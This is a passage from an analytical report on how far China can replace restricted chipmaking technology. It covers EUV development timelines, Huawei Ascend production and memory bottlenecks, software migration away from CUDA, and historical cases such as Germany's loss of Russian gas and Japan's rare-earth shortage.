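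China has hired people who have some of the missing knowledge. Since 2019 it has offered foreign-trained chip specialists signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying homes. Former ASML engineers worked on the Shenzhen prototype under false names. One recruit, Lin Nan, had led ASML's work on light-source technology, and the team he now leads in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. People involved told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without such recruits. Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, had earlier brought engineers with him to SMIC and helped make the chipmaker an international competitor.

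China can also learn directly from ASML's machines. The Shenzhen team used parts from older ASML machines and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, and about 100 recent graduates were taking components apart and reassembling them. Salvaged parts cannot supply an industry, but they let engineers work on the rest of the machine while other teams try to make replacements. Hackers have also repeatedly broken into ASML and related institutions.

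Money is less of a constraint for China than it was for ASML, whose suppliers had to decide whether EUV would ever be profitable. The third phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its priorities. Since the end of 2025, China has required companies that add fab capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers, which gives Chinese toolmakers customers even when their machines are worse. Huawei now coordinates much of the work and has the influence to persuade fabs to try unproven machines.

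It is uncertain how much difference money makes. Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for ASML's newest EUV machines took more than 10 million working hours to develop, or about 5,000 people working for a year. China could easily pay that many engineers, but they could not finish in a year, because they would have to see how one mirror performs before designing the next, and adding engineers does not shorten that wait.

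AI might help with this problem. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and AI systems can already write much of that kind of software. Better simulations could replace some physical tests, and automated laboratories could do others faster. The AI Futures Project considers this a large source of uncertainty, and it is the best reason to think China could move much faster than ASML did. But even with very capable AI, it would take time to polish mirrors and to run machines in a fab long enough to learn how often they break down.

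China might also find a different way to make the light. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce it with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses an electrical discharge together with a laser. If either method worked better than ASML's, China could skip part of the usual development process. Neither is yet part of a machine that makes chips.

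### What could lengthen it

The light source gets the most publicity, but it is still far from ready for production. The Harbin group has reached about 100 watts, against roughly 600 for ASML's production machines. With a sixth of the power, an otherwise identical machine would take about six times as long for each exposure. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes another source, from the start-up Langdao Silex, that produced just over 15 watts in October 2026. The company expects turning it into a product to take three to five years. In 2025, TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* criticized excited reports about an earlier Chinese source, comparing that source to Western technology from 15 years before.

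Optics may be harder. The Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because its builders could not get mirrors as precise as those from Zeiss, which was already a world leader in optics before EUV. Many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research and have little experience of commercial production. ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, and its chief executive told Nikkei Asia that people who work on the light source often know nothing about how the optics work. Hiring a few dozen ASML engineers therefore gives China only part of what the company and its suppliers know.

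Chinese suppliers are also far behind in photoresist, the coating that reacts to the light. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) puts their share of the immersion DUV photoresist market below 1%, and they have barely begun work on EUV photoresist. A fab with Chinese machines and Japanese photoresist would still depend on Japan's government to allow the photoresist exports.

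Lithography machines also have to be improved inside a working fab. ASML improved its EUV machines by watching customers run huge numbers of wafers through them, and a TSMC manager described the two companies as "one team". TSMC, Intel and Samsung also invested in ASML to keep the work going. SMIC has less experience than they did and fewer advanced wafers to spare. Each wafer it uses to test a Chinese machine is one it cannot use to make chips on an ASML machine, while Chinese buyers want every AI chip they can get. If SMIC's yields are already low, its engineers may also struggle to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step ruined a chip.

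A Chinese EUV machine will also need equally advanced tools to etch, coat and measure the wafers, and the United States and its allies restrict many of them. China is catching up faster in those tools than in lithography, but a delay in any of them would delay the testing of an EUV machine.

China's domestic DUV machines will probably produce 7 nm chips on a large scale in the early or middle 2030s, with EUV following in the middle or late 2030s. China's advantages help most with designing a machine, but much of ASML's time went into making one reliable. A breakthrough in AI-assisted engineering could bring both dates forward by years, while failure in optics could delay EUV into the 2040s.

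### Why the slowest step sets the date

Progress on one component can be misleading, because an EUV machine can't work until every component is ready. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, masks and vacuum system for EUV each took about ten years to get close to mass production. Engineers developed them at the same time, but then had to make them work together.

In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the critical path for a country that wants its own EUV chip production.

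| Task | Years needed | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Build the fab | 2 | At once |
| Develop the light source | 4 | At once |
| Develop the moving stages and software | 5 | At once |
| Develop the photoresist | 6 | At once |
| Develop the optics | 8 | At once |
| Combine the parts into a reliable machine | 2 | When all the parts are ready |
| Run trial production and raise the yield | 3 | When the machine and fab are ready |

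The tasks add up to 30 years of work, but the project takes 13 because some of them overlap. The optics take eight years, combining the parts takes two and trial production takes three. The fab is ready after two years but then stands empty for eight, so fast construction does little for a country without machines.

Now suppose a team finishes the light source in two years instead of four. The project still takes 13 years, because it has to wait for the optics. If the optics take five years instead of eight, the project shortens by only two years, to 11, because the photoresist is then the slowest part.

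AI could speed up all the early research at once. If it halved the time for every component, the optics would take four years and the whole project nine. The project would still take more than two-thirds as long as before, because combining the parts and running trial production would take the same five years.

Salvaging foreign optics from old machines could shorten the project from 13 years to 11. Engineers could start combining the parts after six years, when the photoresist is ready, instead of waiting for the domestic optics. Those would be ready after eight years, just in time for trial production. But if the domestic optics behaved differently from the salvaged ones and engineers had to repeat a year of trials, the project would take 12 years.

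A government can slow the project by keeping just one task difficult, because the builder has to finish them all. In this example, a control that delayed the optics by a year would delay the whole project by a year, but one that delayed the light source by three years would not delay it at all. Finding out how Zeiss lenses reached Shanghai may therefore be more useful to the governments that control supply than stopping another shipment of ordinary parts.

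## How far has China replaced restricted hardware since 2019?

China has gone furthest in replacing foreign chip designs, less far in replacing Nvidia's software, and least far in replacing foreign chipmaking equipment. Huawei's main problem has been supply rather than design. It launched its first Ascend chip for training AI models, the 910, in 2019, with TSMC as the manufacturer. After TSMC stopped taking its orders in 2020, Huawei needed another manufacturer, and from the end of 2024 it also needed a new source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

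### Chinese chips and their foreign equivalents

SMIC took over the manufacturing, and by August 2023 it was making 7 nm processors for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone using only DUV machines. It had already made a simpler 7 nm chip for bitcoin mining by 2022. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) compares SMIC's 7 nm phone chips with those that TSMC released in 2018. TSMC had also made those chips without EUV, so SMIC was using a method that TSMC had already shown to work.

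SMIC's next process, N+3, went further. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor from late 2025 that SMIC made on N+3, again with DUV. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, which is between TSMC's 7 nm process of 2018 and its 5 nm process of 2020. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to remain about twice SMIC's through 2030, because the SMIC process after N+3 will add only about 20%.

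| Chinese product | Date | Closest foreign equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC 7 nm phone chip | 2023 | TSMC 7 nm, 2018 | 5 years |
| SMIC N+3 phone chip | 2025 | Between TSMC 7 nm (2018) and 5 nm (2020) | 5 to 7 years |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, with foreign parts | 2025 | Nvidia H100, 2022 (the 910C has four-fifths of its computing power) | At least 3 years |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | Nvidia H100, 2022 (the 950 has half of its computing power) | At least 4 years |
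| CXMT HBM3E memory, in small quantities | 2026 | SK hynix HBM3 (2022) in performance, HBM3E (2024) in name | 2 to 4 years |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Planned for late 2028 | Nvidia B200, late 2024 | 4 years |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that, according to Huawei's own plans, the Ascend 950 has less computing power than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI's likely explanation is that the 910C relied more on foreign parts than it appeared to. A teardown found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, so it replaced two dies of about 665 square millimetres with two of about 400, which are easier to make without defects. The 950 is therefore a better guide to what China can make for itself.

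The performance gap can grow even if Chinese chips stay the same number of years behind. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, almost seven times as many as the 2 quadrillion of Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations had started from a gap of five times and predicted 17 times for 2027. Both forecasts rely on the companies' published roadmaps, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

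The gap is narrower per dollar. If a 950 with fast memory sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and Nvidia's B300 for about $40,000, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. The two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, which can matter more than computing power when a trained model is answering users.

Huawei is also trying to release its chips sooner. Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025) gave late 2027 as the date for the next generation, the Ascend 960. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei brought the training version forward by three quarters in September 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, accounted for the faster roadmap and still expected Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. They note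 that some of the planned gain comes from designing chips for less precise arithmetic, which lets the same silicon do more calculations.

### From wafers to working chips

The number of AI chips China can make in a year depends on how many wafers SMIC can process, how many dies fit on each wafer, how many of those dies work, and how much memory is available.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline scenario, Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 of those monthly wafers. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's.

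SMIC does not publish its yields, but an example from Epoch AI shows how much die size affects them. Suppose 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. Defects land at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. A 400-square-millimetre die has 2.9 times the area, so its chance of working is 0.7 to the power of 2.9, or about 35%. For a die the size of the 910C's, the chance is about 18%.

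| Step for the Ascend 950 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers in a year | 20,000 × 12 | 240,000 |
| Working dies on each wafer | 35% of 140 | About 50 |
| Pairs of working dies in a year | 25 × 240,000 | 6 million |
| Chips that survive packaging | 80% of 6 million | 4.8 million |
| Computing power | Half an H100 each | 2.4 million H100-equivalents |

The 80% packaging yield is Epoch AI's assumption. The calculation helps reconcile two views from TechInsights. In March 2026 it expected N+3 to be unsuitable for data-centre AI chips, because they are so much larger than phone chips. In May, *The $100 Billion Question* (TechInsights, 2026) argued that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give reasonable yields and large volumes. With the yields in this example, each wafer provides about 14 working dies of the old size or 50 of the new one. The 50 smaller dies contain about twice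 as much working silicon in total as the 14 larger ones.

### Why memory sets the limit

Huawei will make far fewer chips than SMIC's wafers would allow. Based on the memory Huawei could get, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, nearly double the 800,000 of 2025. The estimate matches the number Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

| Chip | Source of its memory | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
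|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from earlier purchases and smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half use slower memory, which is better suited to reading a user's question than to writing the reply. A third use foreign HBM. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Epoch AI inferred its estimate of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the estimate highly speculative.

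Making HBM is difficult because one processor needs so many memory dies. An Ascend 950DT with 96 gigabytes has two processor dies and four HBM stacks. If each stack has eight layers, as CXMT's do, that makes 32 memory dies. *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026), drawing on a Reuters report, puts CXMT's yields at 30% for making the memory dies and 70% for stacking them, or about 21% overall. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) gives a range of 20% to 30%. A company that starts production at such yields is either confident it can improve them or has customers who will accept a very high cost.

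CXMT began making HBM3E in small quantities in August 2026 and expected to start mass production at the end of the year, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping chips with HBM from a supplier it had not named. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026.

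In December, Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM, a further sign of shortage. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) also describes a custom memory design that Huawei researchers will present in February 2027. Its connection to the processor is twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. But a conference presentation is little evidence that a factory can make the design in quantity, and until one can, Huawei's customers must look for restricted foreign memory.

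SMIC's capacity for advanced wafers is probably not the main bottleneck. At the yields in the example above, Huawei's 1.5 million chips would take about 11,000 advanced wafers a month, even if SMIC made every die. That is less than a fifth of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. SemiAnalysis also concluded that China could make enough processor dies for a large domestic market. Kok and colleagues cite an analyst who says SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, but that figure probably includes its many older production lines. Wafers could still become the bottleneck if yields are much worse, or once CXMT can make enough memory.

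### Output compared with Nvidia's and with demand

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so its output amounts to about 23 million H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. Huawei's computing power is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce, so all of them together would reach about 5% of Nvidia's total.

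With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would have produced about half a percent of Nvidia's output in 2026. Epoch AI expects this to reach about 1% in 2028, or 1 million H100-equivalents against nearly 100 million. The reason for the gap changes over those two years:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together these make a gap of nearly 200 times.
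- In 2028, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM but gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times.

Even if CXMT solves its production problems, weaker processors will hold Huawei back. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China starts 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but enough for hundreds of simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

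Chinese companies want far more chips than Chinese suppliers can make. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November had about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will produce in 2026. The Institute for Progress had projected that computing power rented abroad would grow in 2027 by about twice that output. Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, and Huawei has admitted that supply cannot keep up.

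Chinese chips look stronger when judged by market share. Nvidia still had 55% of the market in 2025, but by September 2026 Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, also expected Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to dominate. But the US and Chinese governments had both been keeping Nvidia's chips out, so Chinese suppliers could win most of the market while leaving much of the demand unmet.

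Smaller Chinese designers have the same difficulty. The US rule of November 2026 also tightened requirements for the contract chipmakers and packaging companies they use. Biren responded that it had already switched to domestic or in-house alternatives, and Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame said production was going to plan, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). An industry analyst told Yicai that such companies may not know when they can get manufacturing capacity, even if they have enough orders. Investors seem to have had similar doubts, as shares in Biren and Iluvatar fell to their lowest since listing.

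### Leaving Nvidia's software

Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which turns a model's calculations into instructions for Nvidia chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018 and is far less mature. A developer who switches to CANN may have to rewrite the code for common calculations, change how thousands of chips exchange data, and find new ways to recover from faults. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

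By 2026 other companies had succeeded in training large models on Chinese chips. In June the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that was reportedly the largest in China trained on domestic chips (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*). Meituan trained it from scratch on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, after improving fault recovery enough to cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026). The model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6.

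Meituan's figures allow a rough estimate of how well the cluster worked. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of one), and it learned from more than 30 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is less than a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold in the revoked US executive order. The cluster processed about a trillion tokens a day, which implies that training took about a month. At that pace, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take nearly a year. About 11,000 H100s could have worked as fast at the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, so each Chinese chip did less than a quarter of the work of an H100. Meituan used Huawei's communication software, which suggests that the chips were Ascends,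 but how much of the shortfall came from the chips rather than the software depends on which model they were.

China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, released in November, is smaller, with 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. According to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the developers trained the Xing4 series on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building models. They designed the model around the chip, for instance by testing whether fewer but wider layers would run faster. *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (云, 2026) reports that Xing4.1-Preview tied for third place in a Chinese ranking of how well models carry out tasks with software tools, 0.4 points behind the leaders. But many 910Cs contain TSMC dies and South Korean memory, so the Xing4 models may still have depended on foreign factories.

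Most Chinese teams have only partly replaced restricted hardware. 云 notes that many run finished models on Chinese chips, but very few have trained a large one entirely on Chinese chips and software. Running a model is easier than training one, but it has problems too. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, needs a separate add-on to run on Ascend chips, and the add-on replaces much of the original code. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that the add-on offers only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, and that these vary by version.

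Work done for one Chinese chip may also be of little use on another. Huawei's chips use its own software, CANN. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator developed on 224 chips from Hygon, another Chinese designer, using software compatible with AMD's. Its developers still needed substantial help from the server maker's engineers. Cao's *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (2026) describes a further division between companies that favour flexible graphics processors and those that favour chips specialised for AI.

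Software is probably the easiest of these gaps to close, because China does not need restricted machines to write it. Huawei has published many of CANN's components so that outsiders can fix them, and it made the Ascend 950 run programs in a way that is closer to Nvidia's. Each large training run also exposes faults that Huawei can correct. More large runs are under way. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) links to a report that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

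### The machines inside the fabs

SMIC has replaced TSMC as Huawei's manufacturer, but its advanced production lines still use lithography machines imported from ASML. Chinese fabs are only beginning to test domestic ones. CXMT also depends on foreign equipment, and US restrictions limit what it can import as it expands.

Huawei's main plan for getting around SMIC's limits would need more foreign tools. The method, LogicFolding, bonds one layer of processor circuits on top of another so that a chip holds more transistors in the same area. Huawei introduced it in a phone chip in 2026 and reports a 54% increase in density. The company doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack much denser circuits.

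The delay makes sense because yields multiply when dies are stacked. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of all two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would, and bonding would ruin some of those.

The best machines for this bonding come from Europe, and US controls do not cover most of them. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented a competing machine in March 2026, but Epoch AI gives no evidence that it can yet replace the imports. To stack three or more layers, Huawei would also need vertical connections between them, but governments restrict some of the etching and deposition tools used to make those connections.

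## How fast have others replaced an input that was cut off?

Buyers in many industries have lost a supplier, and their experience is a better guide to how buyers adapt than ASML's history, which shows how long it took to develop a machine that nobody had made before. Germany lost its Russian gas in 2022, Japan lost its Chinese rare earths in 2010, and South Korea lost some of its Japanese chipmaking chemicals in 2019. Napoleonic France shut out British cotton yarn, and the Soviet Union spent four decades without free access to Western computers. Germany, Japan and South Korea all got through the first year much better than they had feared. Independent production usually took far longer, and the Soviet Union never caught up.

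### Germany without Russian gas

Germany was buying about 55% of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. When people proposed giving up Russian gas, Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemicals company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies paid for by unions and business associations predicted that a cut-off would reduce output by 6% to 12%. In June Russia began to restrict the flow of gas through the main pipeline, and on 31 August it stopped the flow.

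*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) uses trade, storage and production statistics to trace how Germany made up for the loss of Russian gas. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its earlier consumption and put another 10% into storage. Other sellers, above all Norway, covered 33 percentage points of the combined amount, and lower consumption covered about 20. Industry used 26% less gas than before, and households and small businesses used 17% less.

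Germany has hardly any gas of its own, so it switched to other foreign suppliers, which still required some construction. Its first terminal for liquefied gas opened in December 2022, too late to contribute much that winter, and most of the shipped gas came through terminals in neighbouring countries.

Germany's economy shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Spending on gas rose from about 1% of national expenditure to about 4%. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20%, but the factories that used their products mostly kept running, partly by importing them. BASF, for example, made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, and brought in supplies from its plants abroad.

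Moll and his colleagues were assessing their own March 2022 forecast that a cut-off would reduce Germany's output by 1% to 3%. They also admit that their model left out how falling consumer spending can deepen a recession. But a loss of 12% clearly did not happen, and they calculate that mild weather explains less than 13% of the gas saved in 2022.

### Why substitution gets easier with time

Economists measure how easily buyers can replace one input with others by the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ:

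σ = percentage fall in use of the input, relative to other inputs ÷ percentage rise in its price, relative to theirs

If gas becomes 10% more expensive and firms use 0.5% less of it relative to other inputs, σ is 0.05. If they use 5% less, σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, firms cannot substitute other inputs for gas at all.

The elasticity grows with time because some ways of saving an input take longer than others. A glassmaker cannot switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but may manage it in a few months. Over several years it can build a different furnace, and its customers can redesign their products to use less glass.

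A simple model that Moll and colleagues use shows how much this matters. Let Y be output and g the supply of the scarce input, both as fractions of their normal levels, and let α be the input's normal share of costs. If the supply of everything else stays the same:

Y = [α × g<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − α)]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Suppose the input makes up 1% of costs and a fifth of it disappears, so g is 0.8. If σ is 0.05 in the short run, output falls by 2.7%. If σ rises to 0.5 in the long run, both exponents become −1 and the sum is easy to do by hand:

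Y = 1 ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.8 + 0.99) = 1 ÷ 1.0025 ≈ 0.9975

Output is then only 0.25% below normal. The long-run value is an illustration, not an estimate. The same formula gives the effect of a much deeper cut.

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output if 20% of the input disappears | Loss of output if 80% disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 20% | 80% |
| 0.05 (short run) | 2.7% | 75% |
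| 0.5 (long run) | 0.25% | 4% |

A little flexibility is enough to absorb a small cut but barely helps with a large one. Germany's industries faced a small cut because other sellers had already filled most of the gap. A country that lost nearly all its advanced chips and had no other seller to turn to would be in the right-hand column until it had time to adapt.

The input's share of costs matters too. If the share is 2% instead of 1%, the 20% cut reduces output by 4.5% in the short run rather than 2.7%. AI chips are a small part of any national economy but one of the largest expenses of a company that trains AI models. An AI developer is therefore more like the German fertiliser plants, which did badly, than like Germany as a whole.

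### Rare earths from China

On 7 September 2010 the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim. Within a few weeks Japanese companies reported that Chinese customs officials were blocking shipments of rare earths. China, which supplied more than 90% of Japan's rare earth imports, denied imposing an embargo, and some scholars have found no clear sign of one in the trade data. But *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018) describes a government survey in which all 31 responding companies that traded in rare earths reported some difficulty importing them.

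Japan released the captain within days of the first press reports, so China got its immediate demand before anyone could have opened a mine. Shipments resumed about two months after they stopped.

Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, studied how companies coped with the embargo, partly by interviewing Japanese officials, traders and manufacturers. They chose the episode because conditions looked ideal for an embargo, with one dominant seller and a buyer that badly needed the goods. They concluded that Japan had largely escaped harm. A senior Japanese official had warned that stocks could run out by March or April 2011, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *An Economic Assessment of China’s Rare Earth Policy*, but the embargo ended first. One company, Santoku, had a year's supply of magnet-making waste that it could have recycled. Its customers asked it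 to store more waste instead, which suggests that they were more worried about the future than short of material.

China cut its export quota for rare earths to 30,258 tons in 2010, less than half the 2005 level, and prices soared in the summer of 2011. Companies responded by using less. According to Seaman (2012), Japan imported 28,500 tons in 2010 but only 6,100 in the first half of 2012, an annual rate 57% lower. The Japanese government offered about $513 million in subsidies. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 aimed to reduce or replace the use of rare earths, 62 to recycle them, and only seven to find new suppliers.

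New supply took longer. Lynas, an Australian company with Japanese investors, began sending Japan rare earths from a plant in Malaysia within about three years, but it had been developing its mine since before the embargo. By early 2018 China's share of Japan's imports had fallen to about 60% by weight. The real share may have been higher because, as Vekasi notes, many of the imports from Vietnam originated in Chinese mines. The trade data also do not separate out the scarcer heavy rare earths, which are harder to get outside China.

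In 2010 US government auditors warned that rebuilding an American rare earth supply chain could take up to 15 years. Four years later, Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust* dismissed the threat from China's control of supply. The auditors' warning has held up better, because China could still use its export licences to win concessions from Washington in 2025, even though Japan had found ways to get through a shortage.

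### Chipmaking chemicals from Japan

In July 2019, during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, Japan tightened its export controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide. Sales were still allowed, but exporters now had to apply for individual licences instead of using a general one, according to CISTEC (2019), a Japanese export-control organisation.

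*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compared Japan's exports of these chemicals to South Korea with its exports of similar products and its sales to other countries. Exports of hydrogen fluoride fell by about 97% in the first three months and were still low in 2021. South Korean companies bought more from Taiwan and the United States, although those imports had begun to rise before the controls.

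They also quickly found a supplier at home. By January 2020, six months after the controls began, the South Korean company Soulbrain was producing hydrogen fluoride with impurities of only one part per trillion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'*. ETNews reports that Soulbrain had doubled its production of the high-purity liquid. Soulbrain was expanding an existing business, so a company starting from nothing would need longer.

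Photoresist was harder to replace. Japan's new controls covered mainly the kind used for EUV lithography, which made up less than 1% of the wider trade category by quantity. Three Japanese companies controlled about 90% of the market for it, according to The Japan Times (2019). Samsung turned to a factory in Belgium. The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold relative to the comparison group, mostly because the price per kilogram went up, and Makioka and Zhang infer that buyers had switched to the EUV kind. The Belgian factory was outside the reach of Japan's licensing office, but it was a joint venture of JSR, one of the three Japanese companies, so South Korea still depended on Japanese know-how.

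Japan's share of South Korea's imports of all kinds of photoresist fell from 93.2% in 2018 to 65.4% in 2024, according to SemiMedia (2025). South Korean companies had therefore replaced less than a third of Japan's share in about five years, with government support and while they could still buy from Japan. They also still get some materials and equipment for high-bandwidth memory, a newer product, largely from Japanese companies, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025).

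The direct cost to South Korea seems to have been modest. Its government put 248.5 billion won (about $210 million) into research on materials, parts and equipment immediately after the controls, and a year later 84% of companies in a survey reported no damage, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Paradox of Japan's Export Restrictions*. Japan had helped by licensing some sales of photoresist and polyimide fairly soon, and by allowing one of its two main producers to ship liquid hydrogen fluoride in November 2019.

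The disruption may have spread beyond the restricted chemicals, however. Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands fell by almost 99% in the first quarter of the controls, relative to the comparison group, before recovering. They suggest that companies postponed buying machines because they might not have the chemicals to use in them. A single quarter is weak evidence, because companies buy few of these expensive machines at a time, and a slump in memory chips that year had already given them a reason to wait.

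### Cotton mills and Soviet computers

The two older cases lasted long enough for whole industries to develop. During the Napoleonic Wars (1803–1815), France and its allies tried to keep out British goods, including yarn from Britain's new spinning machines. Smugglers still brought some in, but geography and the course of the war made this much harder in some parts of the French Empire than in others. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used those differences as a natural experiment and found that regions with more protection from British trade built more mechanised spinning capacity.

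The mills kept running after the war. Juhász found that France and Belgium, which had been part of the Empire, still had larger cotton-spinning industries in 1850 than Continental countries without this protection. Regions with more spinning capacity during the war also had higher industrial output per person for decades, though this advantage disappeared later in the century. During the war, however, French weavers and their customers paid more for yarn than British imports would have cost.

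France already had some spinning machines when the wars began, so it had to build and improve mills rather than invent the technology. It also chose the blockade itself, which makes the case more like Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200s than an American export ban. French mill owners had about twelve years to learn during the wars, and without that time the early mills might not have survived British competition.

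The Soviet Union had much more time but did worse. From around 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, including computers and the equipment to make them. Although the Soviet Union had capable computer designers, its planners decided in the late 1960s to copy the System/360, a family of computers that IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies went into production in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

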